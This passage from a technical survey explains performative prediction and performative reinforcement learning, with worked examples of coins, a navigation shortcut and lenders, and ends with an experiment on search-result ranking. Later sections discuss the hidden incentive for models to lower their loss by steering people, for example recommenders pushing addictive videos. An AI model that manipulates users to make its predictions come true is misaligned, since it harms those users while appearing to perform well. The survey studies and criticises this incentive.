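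### When the response model is wrong

The least demanding method in the table depends on a linear response, but people's responses are rarely that simple. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) examines what happens when the learner fits an incorrect response model and optimizes as if it were correct.

Let $e$ be the largest gap, over all models, between the estimated and true performative risk. The learner chooses the model with the lowest estimated risk, so that model's estimated risk is no higher than the true optimum's. Each of these two estimates can be off by at most $e$, so the chosen model's true risk is at most $2e$ above the lowest. Lin and Zrnic split $e$ into two errors. In a broad class of problems, the sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ cases. The misspecification error, which comes from using the wrong kind of response model, does not shrink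 as $n$ grows.

Their example is another coin, which lands on 1 with probability $0.5 + \mu p + \eta p^2$ when the forecaster announces $p$. The forecaster wrongly assumes the probability is $0.5 + bp$ and estimates $b$ from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, the estimate approaches $\mu + 0.75\eta$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, it approaches 0.25.

| Forecaster | Announces | Expected loss |
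|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.9% | 0.228 |
| Optimal under the wrong response model | 75% | 0.219 |
| Truly optimal | 100% | 0.2 |

The wrong response model closes about a third of the gap between the stable forecast and the optimal one. The guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1 above the optimum, but the actual excess is 0.019.

A wrong response model can also lead to a higher loss than the stable value, especially if the learner experiments within a narrow range. Suppose the forecaster of the original coin tries only values from 0 to 0.1 and finds the usual response of 0.2, but doesn't know that the lean stops rising at 0.1, where it is 0.22. The linear model fits all the data perfectly and recommends 0.333, which has a loss of 0.214. The stable value is now 0.22, which has a loss of 0.202. Lin and Zrnic require trial models spread out enough to capture varied responses, which would have exposed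 the mistake here.

They also consider a population in which most people respond as the model assumes but a share $s$ behaves in some other way. If the loss is between 0 and 1, misspecification then adds at most $4s$ to the performative risk. If 5 per cent of people depart from the model, this bound is 0.2, which is more than the stable coin forecaster's entire loss, so the guarantee is reassuring only if the response model is nearly right.

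More recent work extends these results. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds how far the recommended model can be from the true optimum if either the estimated or the true performative risk is strongly convex. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) studies a learner who can't experiment, has data from before deployment, and knows the parameters of the response only to within certain intervals. Even with unlimited data, no method can avoid an error proportional to the width of those intervals. The four coins in the first table show why.

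### When the search is worth its cost

A learner with a stable model can calculate the most that a search could gain. As in the earlier bound on the distance between the stable and optimal models, a model at distance $r$ from the stable one has a loss at least $\gamma r^2/2$ higher on the current data, and deploying it could lower that loss by at most $L\varepsilon r$. The possible gain, $L\varepsilon r - \gamma r^2/2$, is largest at $r = L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where it equals

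$$\frac{(L\varepsilon)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

For the coin, the limit is 0.01 and the actual gain is 0.0042. Halving the sensitivity divides the limit by four, so a search is rarely worthwhile when people respond weakly. Calculating the limit requires a rough estimate of $\varepsilon$. A bank that has retrained several times can get one from its own records by comparing how much its data moved with how much its models changed. But if a recession happened between two models, its effect on the data would look like a response to the second model.

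Experimenting is worthwhile only if the total gain from the better forecast exceeds the extra loss during the experiment. Suppose the coin forecaster runs the two-stage experiment, with 4,000 tosses at 0 and 4,000 at 0.5, instead of continuing to use the stable value. The expected losses are 0.25 and 0.2 per toss, against 0.1875 for the stable value, so the experiment adds 300 in expected loss. The better forecast then reduces the loss by about 0.004 per toss, which makes up for the experiment after about 74,000 more tosses. An experiment a tenth of the size would add 30 in expected loss and capture about 70 per cent of the gain on average, so it would make up for its extra loss after about 10,000 more tosses. A forecaster who expects only 5,000 more tosses does better with the stable value than with either experiment.

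Each new deployment also has a cost for a bank, but performative regret treats deploying a new model the same as collecting more data from the current one. Jagadeesan and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the effect on the people the models are used on. Every trial model makes real decisions about those people, and the two-stage method chooses its trial models at random. Ruling out bad models without deploying them reduces the harm, though the algorithm may still deploy a poor model to learn about better ones nearby.

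Fybish and Susnjak suggest that practitioners judge the strength of the feedback and the severity of its consequences separately before deciding how much to intervene. Strong feedback makes searching for an optimum more valuable, but if a wrong prediction can kill a patient, a hospital can't deploy poor models to measure the response. It would have to rely on a response model built from medical knowledge and existing records, and accept that this model may be wrong.

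## Reinforcement learning when the environment responds to the policy

A credit model makes one prediction per applicant, but many systems make long series of decisions in which each affects the next. What a video recommender shows a viewer now affects what the viewer wants to watch later. *Reinforcement learning* trains such systems to collect as much reward as possible over time. It normally assumes that the environment's rules are fixed, so a video can change a viewer's mood, but moods always respond to videos in the same way. That assumption fails if viewers get to know the recommender and change how they use it.

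*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends performative prediction to reinforcement learning in which the environment responds to the policy. Its examples are recommender systems, which change who uses a platform and how, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

### The policy-dependent decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process has states $s$, actions $a$, a starting distribution $\rho(s)$, transition probabilities $P(s, a, s')$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and rewards $r(s, a)$. A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of its value. (In this section $\gamma$ is the discount factor, not the curvature of a loss.) A *policy-dependent* Markov decision process has the same components, but its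 transitions $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$ depend on the deployed policy $\pi$, much as the data depend on the deployed model in performative prediction.

Let $V(\pi, \pi')$ be the expected discounted reward from following $\pi'$ in the environment that $\pi$ produces. It corresponds to the decoupled risk with the sign reversed. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy earns more in the environment it produces, and performatively optimal if it has the highest $V(\pi, \pi)$:

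$$\pi_{\mathrm{PS}} \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V(\pi_{\mathrm{PS}}, \pi'), \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{PO}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \pi).$$

Mandal and colleagues work with *occupancy measures* instead of policies. The occupancy $d(s, a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. All the occupancies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The total reward is simply $\sum d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the possible occupancies are those that satisfy a flow equation for every state:

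$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} d(s',a)\,P(s',a,s).$$

The visits to a state equal the starts in that state plus the discounted transitions into it. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total visits to $s$ gives the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in $s$.

The change of variables matters because the proof that a stable policy exists requires any average of two best policies to also be a best policy. Suppose a driver can take the main road or a shortcut, and both are equally good as long as the driver turns left at the end of the shortcut. One best policy takes the shortcut and turns left. Another takes the main road and would turn right at the end of the shortcut, which does no harm because it never gets there. Averaging the two policies state by state produces one that takes the shortcut half the time and turns the wrong way on half of those trips. Averaging their occupancies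 avoids this, because every visit to the end of the shortcut comes from the policy that turns left.

The proof also requires that rewards and transitions move smoothly with the occupancies:

$$\lVert r_d - r_{d'} \rVert \le \varepsilon_r \lVert d - d' \rVert, \qquad \lVert P_d - P_{d'} \rVert \le \varepsilon_p \lVert d - d' \rVert.$$

A stable occupancy measure then exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, however large the sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are. As in the supervised case, retraining may still not converge to one.

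### A shortcut that fills up

One state is enough to show why. Suppose a navigation app sends a share $p$ of its drivers by a shortcut and the rest by the main road. The shortcut pays $1 - p$, because it gets slower as more drivers use it, and the main road always pays 0.4. The average reward is

$$p(1-p) + 0.4(1-p) = (1-p)(p + 0.4).$$

The stable share is 0.6. Both routes then give a reward of 0.4, so the app has no reason to move anyone, but the drivers do no better than if nobody had used the shortcut. The optimal share is 0.3, with an average reward of 0.49. The shortcut then gives 0.7 and the other route 0.4, so an app going by its records would send more drivers to the shortcut. Each extra driver would gain 0.3 but slow down everyone already on it.

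Plain retraining reaches neither share. If nobody uses the shortcut, its reward is 1, so the app sends everyone there. The reward then drops to 0, so the app sends everyone back.

Now add a penalty for lopsided policies. Given the current share $p$, the app chooses a new share $q$ to maximize

$$q(1-p) + 0.4(1-q) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(q^2 + (1-q)^2\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is $q = \tfrac12 + (0.6 - p)/(2\lambda)$, or $0.8 - p/2$ when $\lambda = 1$.

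| Round | Share, no penalty | Average reward | Share, $\lambda = 1$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Later | 0 or 1 | 0.40 or 0 | settles at 0.533 | 0.436 |

Each round multiplies the distance to the final share by $1/(2\lambda)$, so retraining converges whenever $\lambda$ is above one half. The final share is $(\lambda + 0.6)/(2\lambda + 1)$, which falls from 0.6 toward an even split as the penalty grows.

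Here the bias happens to help, because the even split and the optimum are both below 0.6. If the main road gave a reward of 0.7, the stable share would be 0.3 and the optimal share 0.15. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty would then raise the share to 0.433 and lower the average reward from 0.70 to 0.64.

### Why the penalty makes retraining settle

Without a penalty, the total reward is linear in the occupancies, so the best policy usually takes a single action in each state. A tiny change in rewards can then make a completely different policy best. Mandal and colleagues subtract $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2$ from the total reward, where $d$ is the vector of occupancies, so that the best policy changes gradually as the rewards change.

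Perdomo and colleagues' proof for supervised learning doesn't carry over directly, because it compares two models that are both available whatever the data. In reinforcement learning, the environment also determines which occupancies are possible. If pedestrians start crossing in front of a timid car, the car may no longer be able to reach some streets as often as before, whatever it does. Mandal and colleagues deal with this by working with the dual of the optimization problem.

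1. Each state gets a price $h(s)$, which stands for what one more visit there is worth.
2. At given prices, the best occupancies have a simple formula:
$$d(s,a) = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,h(s') - h(s)\Big]\right).$$
3. The right prices are those at which these occupancies satisfy the flow equations. Finding them is a minimization problem whose allowed range never changes, and its curvature is $A(1-\gamma)^2/\lambda$, where $A$ is the number of actions. A small change in rewards or transitions therefore changes the prices only a little.
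4. The formula turns a small change in prices into a small change in occupancies. If $\lambda$ is large enough, this change is smaller than the change in occupancies that caused it.

The app needs only one price. If we ignore later steps and set $\lambda = 1$, the price must make the two shares add up to 1. When the shortcut's reward is 1, the price is 0.2 and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. When the shortcut's reward is 0.2, the price falls to −0.2 and the shares are 0.4 and 0.6.

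For $S$ states, Mandal and colleagues' theorem requires

$$\lambda > \lambda_0 = \frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Retraining then comes within $\delta$ of the stable occupancy measure in at most $\frac{2}{1-\mu}\ln\frac{2}{\delta(1-\gamma)}$ rounds, where $\mu = \lambda_0/\lambda$. This convergence holds for any sensitivity if the penalty is large enough.

The required penalty can be much larger than necessary, however. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the app's retraining settles for any $\lambda$ above 0.05, but the theorem requires about 17,000. At that weight, the app would send almost exactly half its drivers down the shortcut regardless of the routes' rewards. The theorem shows that retraining can settle, but it is a poor guide to choosing $\lambda$.

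Mandal and colleagues also bound how much reward is lost to the penalty. With a suitable $\lambda$, switching to another policy in the environment that retraining ends with would gain at most order $S^{3/2}(\varepsilon_r + S\varepsilon_p)/(1-\gamma)^6$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ is a million, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 10 if no single reward exceeds 1. Their bound on the gap to the optimal policy is proportional to the two-thirds power of the sensitivity when the sensitivity is small, so halving the sensitivity reduces the bound by only about 37 per cent. They expect a more careful analysis to improve both results.

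A similar theorem holds for a learner that takes one gradient step per deployment. The step can produce occupancies that are impossible in the new environment, so the learner moves to the nearest possible ones. The theorem uses a step size of $1/\lambda$, which gives exactly the same result as solving the full penalized problem. Shorter steps damp the changes between deployments. With $\lambda = 0.4$, for example, full retraining makes the app's share alternate between 0 and 1, but half-steps settle at 0.556.

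Short steps would lead the app to the true stable share of 0.6 even without a penalty, but this doesn't hold in general. In rock–paper–scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's policy, unpenalized steps of a fixed size spiral away from the even mix.

Mandal and colleagues left open how hard it is to find a stable policy without the penalty. It is hard even with one state and rewards that are linear in the policy. A stable policy is then a strategy in a two-player game that is a best response to itself, and finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, like the supervised problems that Anagnostides and colleagues studied.

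### Learning from the deployed policy's records

So far the learner has known the new rewards and transitions exactly. When it has only a sample of them, reinforcement learning is harder than supervised prediction. A bank can score any model on its repayment records, because they contain each applicant's features and outcome. The app's records show what drivers earned on the routes it sent them on, but not what they would have earned on other routes.

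Mandal and colleagues therefore assume *overlap*, meaning that for some number $B$, the best policy for the new environment would take each action in each state at most $B$ times as often as the deployed policy does. If the app sends 2 per cent of drivers down the shortcut and its next policy (with $\lambda = 1$) would send 79 per cent, $B$ must be at least 39.5. If the app sends nobody down the shortcut, no value of $B$ is enough. The learner weights each record by how often the candidate policy would take that action relative to the deployed policy.

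The theorem requires twice the penalty of the exact version, and the data needed per round grow as $B^2/\delta^4$, so halving the tolerated error $\delta$ takes sixteen times as many records. The deployed policy doesn't have to try actions that the next policy would avoid, but the learner can't be sure which actions those are without trying them.

### Experiments on a grid

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a small simulated grid world. One agent, the *principal*, steers an actor toward a goal, and a group of followers can override its moves by majority vote. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary step, 0.02 for some cells and 0.5 for hazardous cells. A follower who intervenes receives a further penalty of 0.05. Each follower plans with a slightly different map, so the followers sometimes disagree with the principal about the best route.

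The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the followers respond to the principal's policy. If intervening looks better than not intervening by 0.01, they intervene with probability 52.5 per cent at $\beta = 10$ and 88 per cent at $\beta = 200$. To the principal, the followers are part of an environment that changes whenever the principal's policy changes.

All runs used $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 rounds. With the penalty weight $\lambda = 1$, retraining converged when the followers' response was smooth enough but did not converge at $\beta = 200$. With $\beta = 10$, it converged only when $\lambda$ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. Gradient steps converged when the step size was at most about $1/\lambda$ and diverged when it was much larger.

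To test learning from samples, the experimenters had the principal use recorded runs of up to 100 steps, and they repeated everything with 20 random seeds. More runs brought the policies closer to the stable one. With 500 or 1,000 runs per round, the weighting method did better than estimating the rewards and transitions and then planning with the estimates.

These results agree with the theory's qualitative predictions, and retraining worked far outside the theory's numerical conditions. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem covers $\lambda = 1$ only if $S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)$ is below about 0.000008. The plots show how much the policy changed from round to round and how well it suited the current environment, but they don't compare its reward with that of the optimal policy. We therefore can't tell from them how much reward the principal lost by accepting a stable policy.

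### Environments that change gradually

People rarely adjust to a new policy immediately. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this delay by making each round's rewards and transitions depend on both the current policy and the previous round's rewards and transitions. The parameter $\iota$ measures how strongly the environment responds to the policy, and $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the environment depends on its own past. The paper compares three retraining schedules, two of which come from supervised learning.

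| Schedule | When it retrains | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Every round | The latest round |
| Delayed retraining | Every $k$ rounds | The latest round |
| Mixed delayed retraining | Every $k$ rounds | All $k$ rounds, with more from recent ones |

Delayed retraining gives the environment time to settle. In Rank and colleagues' bounds, it requires fewer retrainings and, when $\iota$ is small, a much smaller penalty, but it may take more rounds in total.

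These bounds give sufficient conditions, and waiting can also do harm. Suppose the shortcut's payoff moves only halfway toward $1 - p$ in each round, and let $\lambda = 0.4$. If the app starts with everyone on the main road and retrains every round, the share it sends to the shortcut goes to 1, 0.625, 0.547 and 0.557, and settles at 0.556. If it waits four rounds or more between changes, the share never settles, because the drivers' slow response no longer damps the changes.

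Rank and colleagues devised the mixed schedule, in which each round supplies $v$ times as many samples as the one before. With $k = 3$ and $v = 1.1$, the three rounds supply about 30, 33 and 37 per cent of the data. The method needs fewer samples per round than delayed retraining, and the reduction is largest when the environment changes slowly, because old data are then nearly as informative as new. With $v = 1.1$ and long waits, it needs only about 9 per cent as many samples per round.

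They tested the schedules in a similar grid world with 1,000 recorded runs per round, 20 repetitions and nearly 12,000 deployments. In each round, the second agent's policy moved by a share $w$ toward its new response. The mixed schedule settled fastest at both $w = 0.5$ and $w = 0.15$, although it retrained only a third as often as plain retraining. The theorem for the mixed schedule requires $v$ to be above $1/\epsilon$, which is 2 when $w = 0.5$, so the value of 1.1 in the experiment worked without a guarantee. They measured each run's distance from the average of its own last ten policies, which shows how quickly a schedule settles but not how good the final policy is. No recommender could change its policy thousands of times while its users adapted to each version.

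### Many states and false records

The bounds so far grow quickly with the number of states, and a recommender may have millions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each combination of state and action by $D$ features, such as a video's length and a viewer's age. Rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features, and deploying a policy changes the weights. The penalty now applies to the total amount of each feature that the policy collects.

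The number of samples per round grows as $D^5$ but doesn't depend on the number of states. For an ordinary problem in which each state-action pair has its own feature, the required penalty is smaller than in the 2023 theorem by a factor of $S^{3/2}/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million for 100 states and $\gamma = 0.9$.

The improvement adds a requirement that the sensitivity of the transitions stay below a ceiling, and no penalty can make up for exceeding it. The ceiling is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^2$, so it falls to about a quarter when the learner looks twice as far ahead. The features must also distinguish between policies. If two videos have the same features but viewers see them in different situations, several policies can have the same feature totals, and retraining may settle on one that isn't stable.

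Real records may also contain false entries. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point to fake accounts that manipulate recommenders and users who deliberately feed chatbots bad data. They assume an adversary can replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the recorded rewards and next states with arbitrary values.

Their remedy replaces some of the averages in the calculation with a more robust estimate, which discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of values furthest from the median and averages the rest. If five drivers report rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 50, the ordinary average is 10.4 and the robust one is 0.5. The learner also adds a little to every occupancy so that it keeps trying every action. Retraining then ends near a stable policy, and the error due to corruption is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so cutting the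 share of false records to a quarter of its previous level halves that error.

Pollatos and colleagues tested this on an 8 × 8 grid where, as on the shortcut, each cell's reward depended on how often the deployed policy visited it. With 1 per cent of records corrupted, ordinary retraining swung more widely as the false rewards got larger, while the robust version hardly changed. Both got worse as the share of corrupted records increased. The policy affected only rewards in this test, so it gives little evidence about corruption when transitions respond too.

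### Aiming at the optimal policy

All these methods look for a stable policy, so they can miss how changing the policy changes the rewards. In the app example, suppose half the drivers use the shortcut, which gives a reward of 0.5, compared with 0.4 on the main road. If those rewards stayed fixed, raising the share to 0.6 would increase the average reward from 0.45 to 0.46. But the change also alters the rewards, and the average would fall to 0.40. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) makes the same point about agents that improve themselves: even a fixed outside verifier can choose the wrong update if deploying that update changes the world in which the verifier evaluates it.

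The app could instead deploy shares of 0.4 and 0.6 and wait for traffic to adjust. It would earn 0.48 and 0.40, which shows that the average reward falls by about 0.4 per unit increase in the share. Ordinary policy-gradient methods measure only how the reward changes with the share at current payoffs, which is $0.6 - p$, or 0.1 at a share of 0.5. They omit the share's effect on the payoffs, which contributes $-p$, or −0.5. With many states, the omitted part also includes the policy's effect on transitions, which the learner usually doesn't know.

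Chen and Huang (2025) use such comparisons in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, which presents what they describe as the first polynomial-time method to converge to the optimal policy. Like the derivative-free methods in supervised learning, the method needs only the total reward of each policy it tries.

Their penalty rewards randomness by adding $-\lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ to the reward for an action taken with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, so rarer actions earn a larger bonus. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the app's best share is about 0.40, which gives an average reward of 0.48 excluding the bonus. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best share is about 0.33 and the average reward is 0.489.

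The bonus matters more when an action's reward rises with how often it is chosen. Suppose a recommender shows a film to a share $p$ of its viewers, who enjoy it more when others have seen it, so that its reward is $p$. Showing anything else gives a reward of 0.4. The average reward, $p^2 + 0.4(1-p)$, has one peak of 0.4 at $p = 0$ and another of 1 at $p = 1$. Without the bonus, a learner that starts at $p = 0.1$ and follows the gradient of the average reward moves to $p = 0$ and stays there. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bonus removes the lower peak, and the learner reaches about $p = 0.953$ from any start. The average reward there, excluding the bonus, is 0.927, so the learner avoids getting stuck at the lower peak but ends up 0.073 below the maximum.

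Chen and Huang prove that this happens in general if the penalty dominates the environment's response. Any policy that small changes can't improve is then optimal for the penalized reward. They assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits each state at least a fraction $D > 0$ of the time. (This $D$ is unrelated to the number of features above.) The algorithm has four steps.

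1. It picks random directions in which to change the policy and, for each one, deploys two policies shifted slightly in opposite directions.
2. It estimates the slope of the reward from the differences between their rewards.
3. In each state, it finds the action with the steepest slope and moves the policy a little toward taking that action almost always. Every other action keeps a small minimum probability, because the slope of the bonus becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero.
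4. It repeats this many times and keeps the policy that had the least room for improvement.

The method needs to evaluate a number of policies that grows as $\epsilon^{-4}\ln(1/\epsilon)$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best penalized reward, so halving the error takes more than sixteen times as many evaluations. Although this number is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, each evaluation requires the environment to respond to a new policy, which makes the method impractical for an app that has to wait for real drivers.

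The condition on the penalty is also strict. As in the linear case, a heavier penalty can't compensate for transitions that respond too strongly. Under Chen and Huang's formula, the transition sensitivity can be at most about 0.0000007 for ten equally visited states, four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the condition fails, the policy may be worse than the optimum by an amount that grows with the number of states and with how far the condition is from being met. In their simulation, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the method still did better than repeated retraining, whether or not they counted the bonus.

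*Performative policy gradient*, cited in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also aims at optimality. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* takes a different approach, using an agent that evaluates whole policies by their reward in the worst case it considers possible. The agent chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but the implementation handles only problems without states.

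### Two neighbouring problems

Bell and colleagues' Newcomblike decision process is the same mathematical object as the policy-dependent decision process, but their learner updates its action values, and so its policy, at every step, while the environment responds to the current policy. In Mandal and colleagues' setting, the learner deploys a policy, the environment responds, and the learner computes a whole new policy from what it observes. Unlike Bell and colleagues' theorem, theirs guarantees that learning converges, but only with a penalty that changes which policy it converges to. Strong ratifiability is a notion of equilibrium for Bell and colleagues' setting, although Mandal and colleagues say that setting has none. The app's only strongly ratifiable share is its stable share, 0.6.

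A learner can also face this problem in a world that doesn't respond to it. In *active inference*, a framework from neuroscience, an agent plans with its own model of the world and chooses actions partly to improve that model. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that the rewards and transitions the agent plans with depend on its last policy when it refits its model to the data that policy produced. For instance, a robot that avoids icy roads may keep a wrong model of ice and go on avoiding them. The dependence disappears in the long run if the model can represent the world exactly, the agent always knows which state it is in, and every policy visits every state. The policy then affects only how often the agent sees each transition, not what its model converges to. The paper leaves convergence in other cases to future work.

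## Learning people's behaviour and steering it

A video recommender can lower its loss by learning what viewers like, or by showing them one kind of video until they like little else. Anyone who wants to minimize a model's performative risk has to decide whether lowering the loss in the second way is an improvement.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two. If $\varphi$ is the model in use and $\theta$ is a candidate to replace it, then

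$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{DPR}(\varphi, \theta) + \big[\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \theta) - \mathrm{DPR}(\varphi, \theta)\big].$$

The first term is the candidate's loss on current data, and a firm that reduces it is *learning*. The bracketed term is the change in that loss once people have responded to the candidate, and a firm that makes it negative is *steering*.

Suppose the coin forecaster moves from the stable value, 0.25, to the optimal one, 0.333. The loss on the current tosses rises by 0.0069, but the coin's response then lowers it by 0.0111, so the entire gain comes from steering. Retraining also steers the coin, as a side effect. When the forecaster who ignored the feedback moves from 0.2 to 0.25, the loss falls by 0.0065. Learning accounts for only 0.0015 of that, and steering accounts for the rest.

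### When changing people is the purpose

Many predictions are meant to change what people do. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. If the warnings work, drivers brake and the predicted collisions do not happen, so the system's loss rises even though it has done what its designers wanted.

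Steering can also lower the loss while leaving people worse off. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a platform could reward creators for making videos of a consistent type, whose popularity is easier to predict, or recommend addictive videos. Suppose a viewer watches football half the time and news the other half. A recommender that always predicts football is right half the time. If it shows football until the viewer chooses it 90 per cent of the time, the same prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, but the recommender has learned nothing about the viewer's original tastes.

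For Krueger and colleagues, the difference is whether the change serves the designers' goal. The designers of the warning system wanted fewer collisions, while the designers of a news recommender wanted to predict the interests its users already had. A loss that counts only prediction errors doesn't distinguish these cases. Supporters of optimality can answer that the designer should put the goal into the loss, as the bank did when it added a penalty for each default. Steering that lowers the loss is then a gain by the designer's own standard.

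Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, have two objections to such steering. First, it assumes that people have already agreed on the goal, although officials often want predictions to help them choose one. Second, steering may stop working when the people who use the predictions notice it. In an invented example, caseworkers in Graz reserve training places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. The modellers want to help more women into training, so they label more of them as moderate risks. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, suspect that the model understates risk, and start reserving places for people labelled low-risk, who are more often men. The modellers had measured how caseworkers respond to forecasts they trust, so their measurements no longer apply once the steering has made the caseworkers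 distrust the forecasts.

### How much can a firm steer?

Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power* as the most that it could change people's data, on average, by any action available to it. Let $z_i$ be person $i$'s current data and $z_i^f$ the data that would result if the firm took action $f$. With $N$ people, the average change that the action causes is

$$\Delta(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\big[d(z_i, z_i^f)\big],$$

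where $d$ measures how far apart two people's data are. The firm's performative power, $P$, is the largest value of $\Delta(f)$ over all the actions it could take.

An investigator chooses the population, the data, the measure of distance and the actions. For a video platform, the data could be the hours each viewer spends on radical content, or the features of each creator's videos. The investigator doesn't need to know the firm's aims or define its market, and defining the market is often the hardest part of a competition case. Measuring the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on $P$.

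A firm with little power has little to gain from steering. If $\theta_{\mathrm{SL}}$ is the model that best fits the data from some past deployment $\varphi$, and $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\mathrm{SL}}) \le \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}) + 4LP.$$

The data under any model is within $P$ of today's data, so the data under any two models are within $2P$ of each other. Moving a model from one dataset to the other therefore changes its loss by at most $2LP$. The proof applies this bound once to the fitted model and once to the optimal one, and uses the fact that the fitted model does at least as well as the optimal one on the data from $\varphi$.

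Power depends on what people would lose by going elsewhere. The lender's applicants would spend up to ten units of effort on a loan, at one unit per point of credit score, so no cutoff can move them more than ten points from their starting scores. If they could get a loan worth seven units elsewhere, they would move at most three points to get this one. The bound on $P$ is twice these figures, because a new rule could move someone from one end of their range to the other. A lender that could set a separate rule for each applicant would have the most power, since a single cutoff affects only people who start near it.

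Competition can remove performative power altogether. Suppose two lenders offer identical loans, applicants go to whichever has the lower cutoff, and a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses. At any profitable cutoff, one lender can take all the applicants by going slightly lower, so the cutoff falls from 60 to 10, where neither makes a profit. A lender that then raised its cutoff would lose its applicants to the other, and one that lowered it would lose money, so neither can change anyone's behaviour. But half of the loans go to people who will not repay, so zero performative power doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The result also depends on the services being perfect substitutes, and a viewer with years of history on one platform can't switch so easily.

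Hardt and colleagues also connect competition with the choice between stability and optimality. Suppose that $C$ forecasters announce values for the same set of coins, each coin follows one forecaster at random, and every forecaster is scored on all the coins. If each takes account of its own influence, they settle on

$$\theta = \frac{\mu}{1 - \varepsilon - \varepsilon/C}.$$

With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, a single forecaster chooses the optimal value, 0.333. Two choose 0.286, ten choose 0.256, and a very large number come close to the stable value, 0.25. If they colluded, they would all choose 0.333. In this model, a competitive market produces the stable forecast and a monopoly produces the optimal one.

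### An experiment on web search

The comparisons of algorithms on the credit market, bankruptcy records, spam filter and grid worlds all used simulated responses, so they show how well an algorithm performs under a given response but not how strongly real people respond.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how the order of search results affects real users' clicks in *An engine not a camera*. They wrote a browser extension that took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange Google and Bing pages before the user saw them. For each Google search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or hide these and swap the top two results. The only change it made on Bing was to swap the top two results. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

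The 85 participants used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024 and made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently just after joining the study. They also discarded pages that the extension could not read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99 per cent of them on Google. The table shows what happened on Google to the result it had ranked first. The last two rows cover only searches for which Google showed a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total.

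| Change to the page | Effect on clicks on Google's top result |
|---|---|
| Moved to second place | Fell from 43% to 24% of searches, a loss of 44% |
| Moved to third place | Fell by 27 points, a loss of more than half |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | A loss of 44% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added, and moved to second place | A loss of 66% |

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, which would not happen if users clicked only according to fixed preferences. If an engine ranked results by clicks, its own click data would therefore support several different orders, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. But Google's order also reflected relevance, since its top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

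Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with the European Commission's case against Google in mind. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for demoting rival price-comparison sites and displaying its own prominently, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. In a worked example, the researchers suppose that a site gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent of those while it is among the top two results. They estimate that Google could then redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic.

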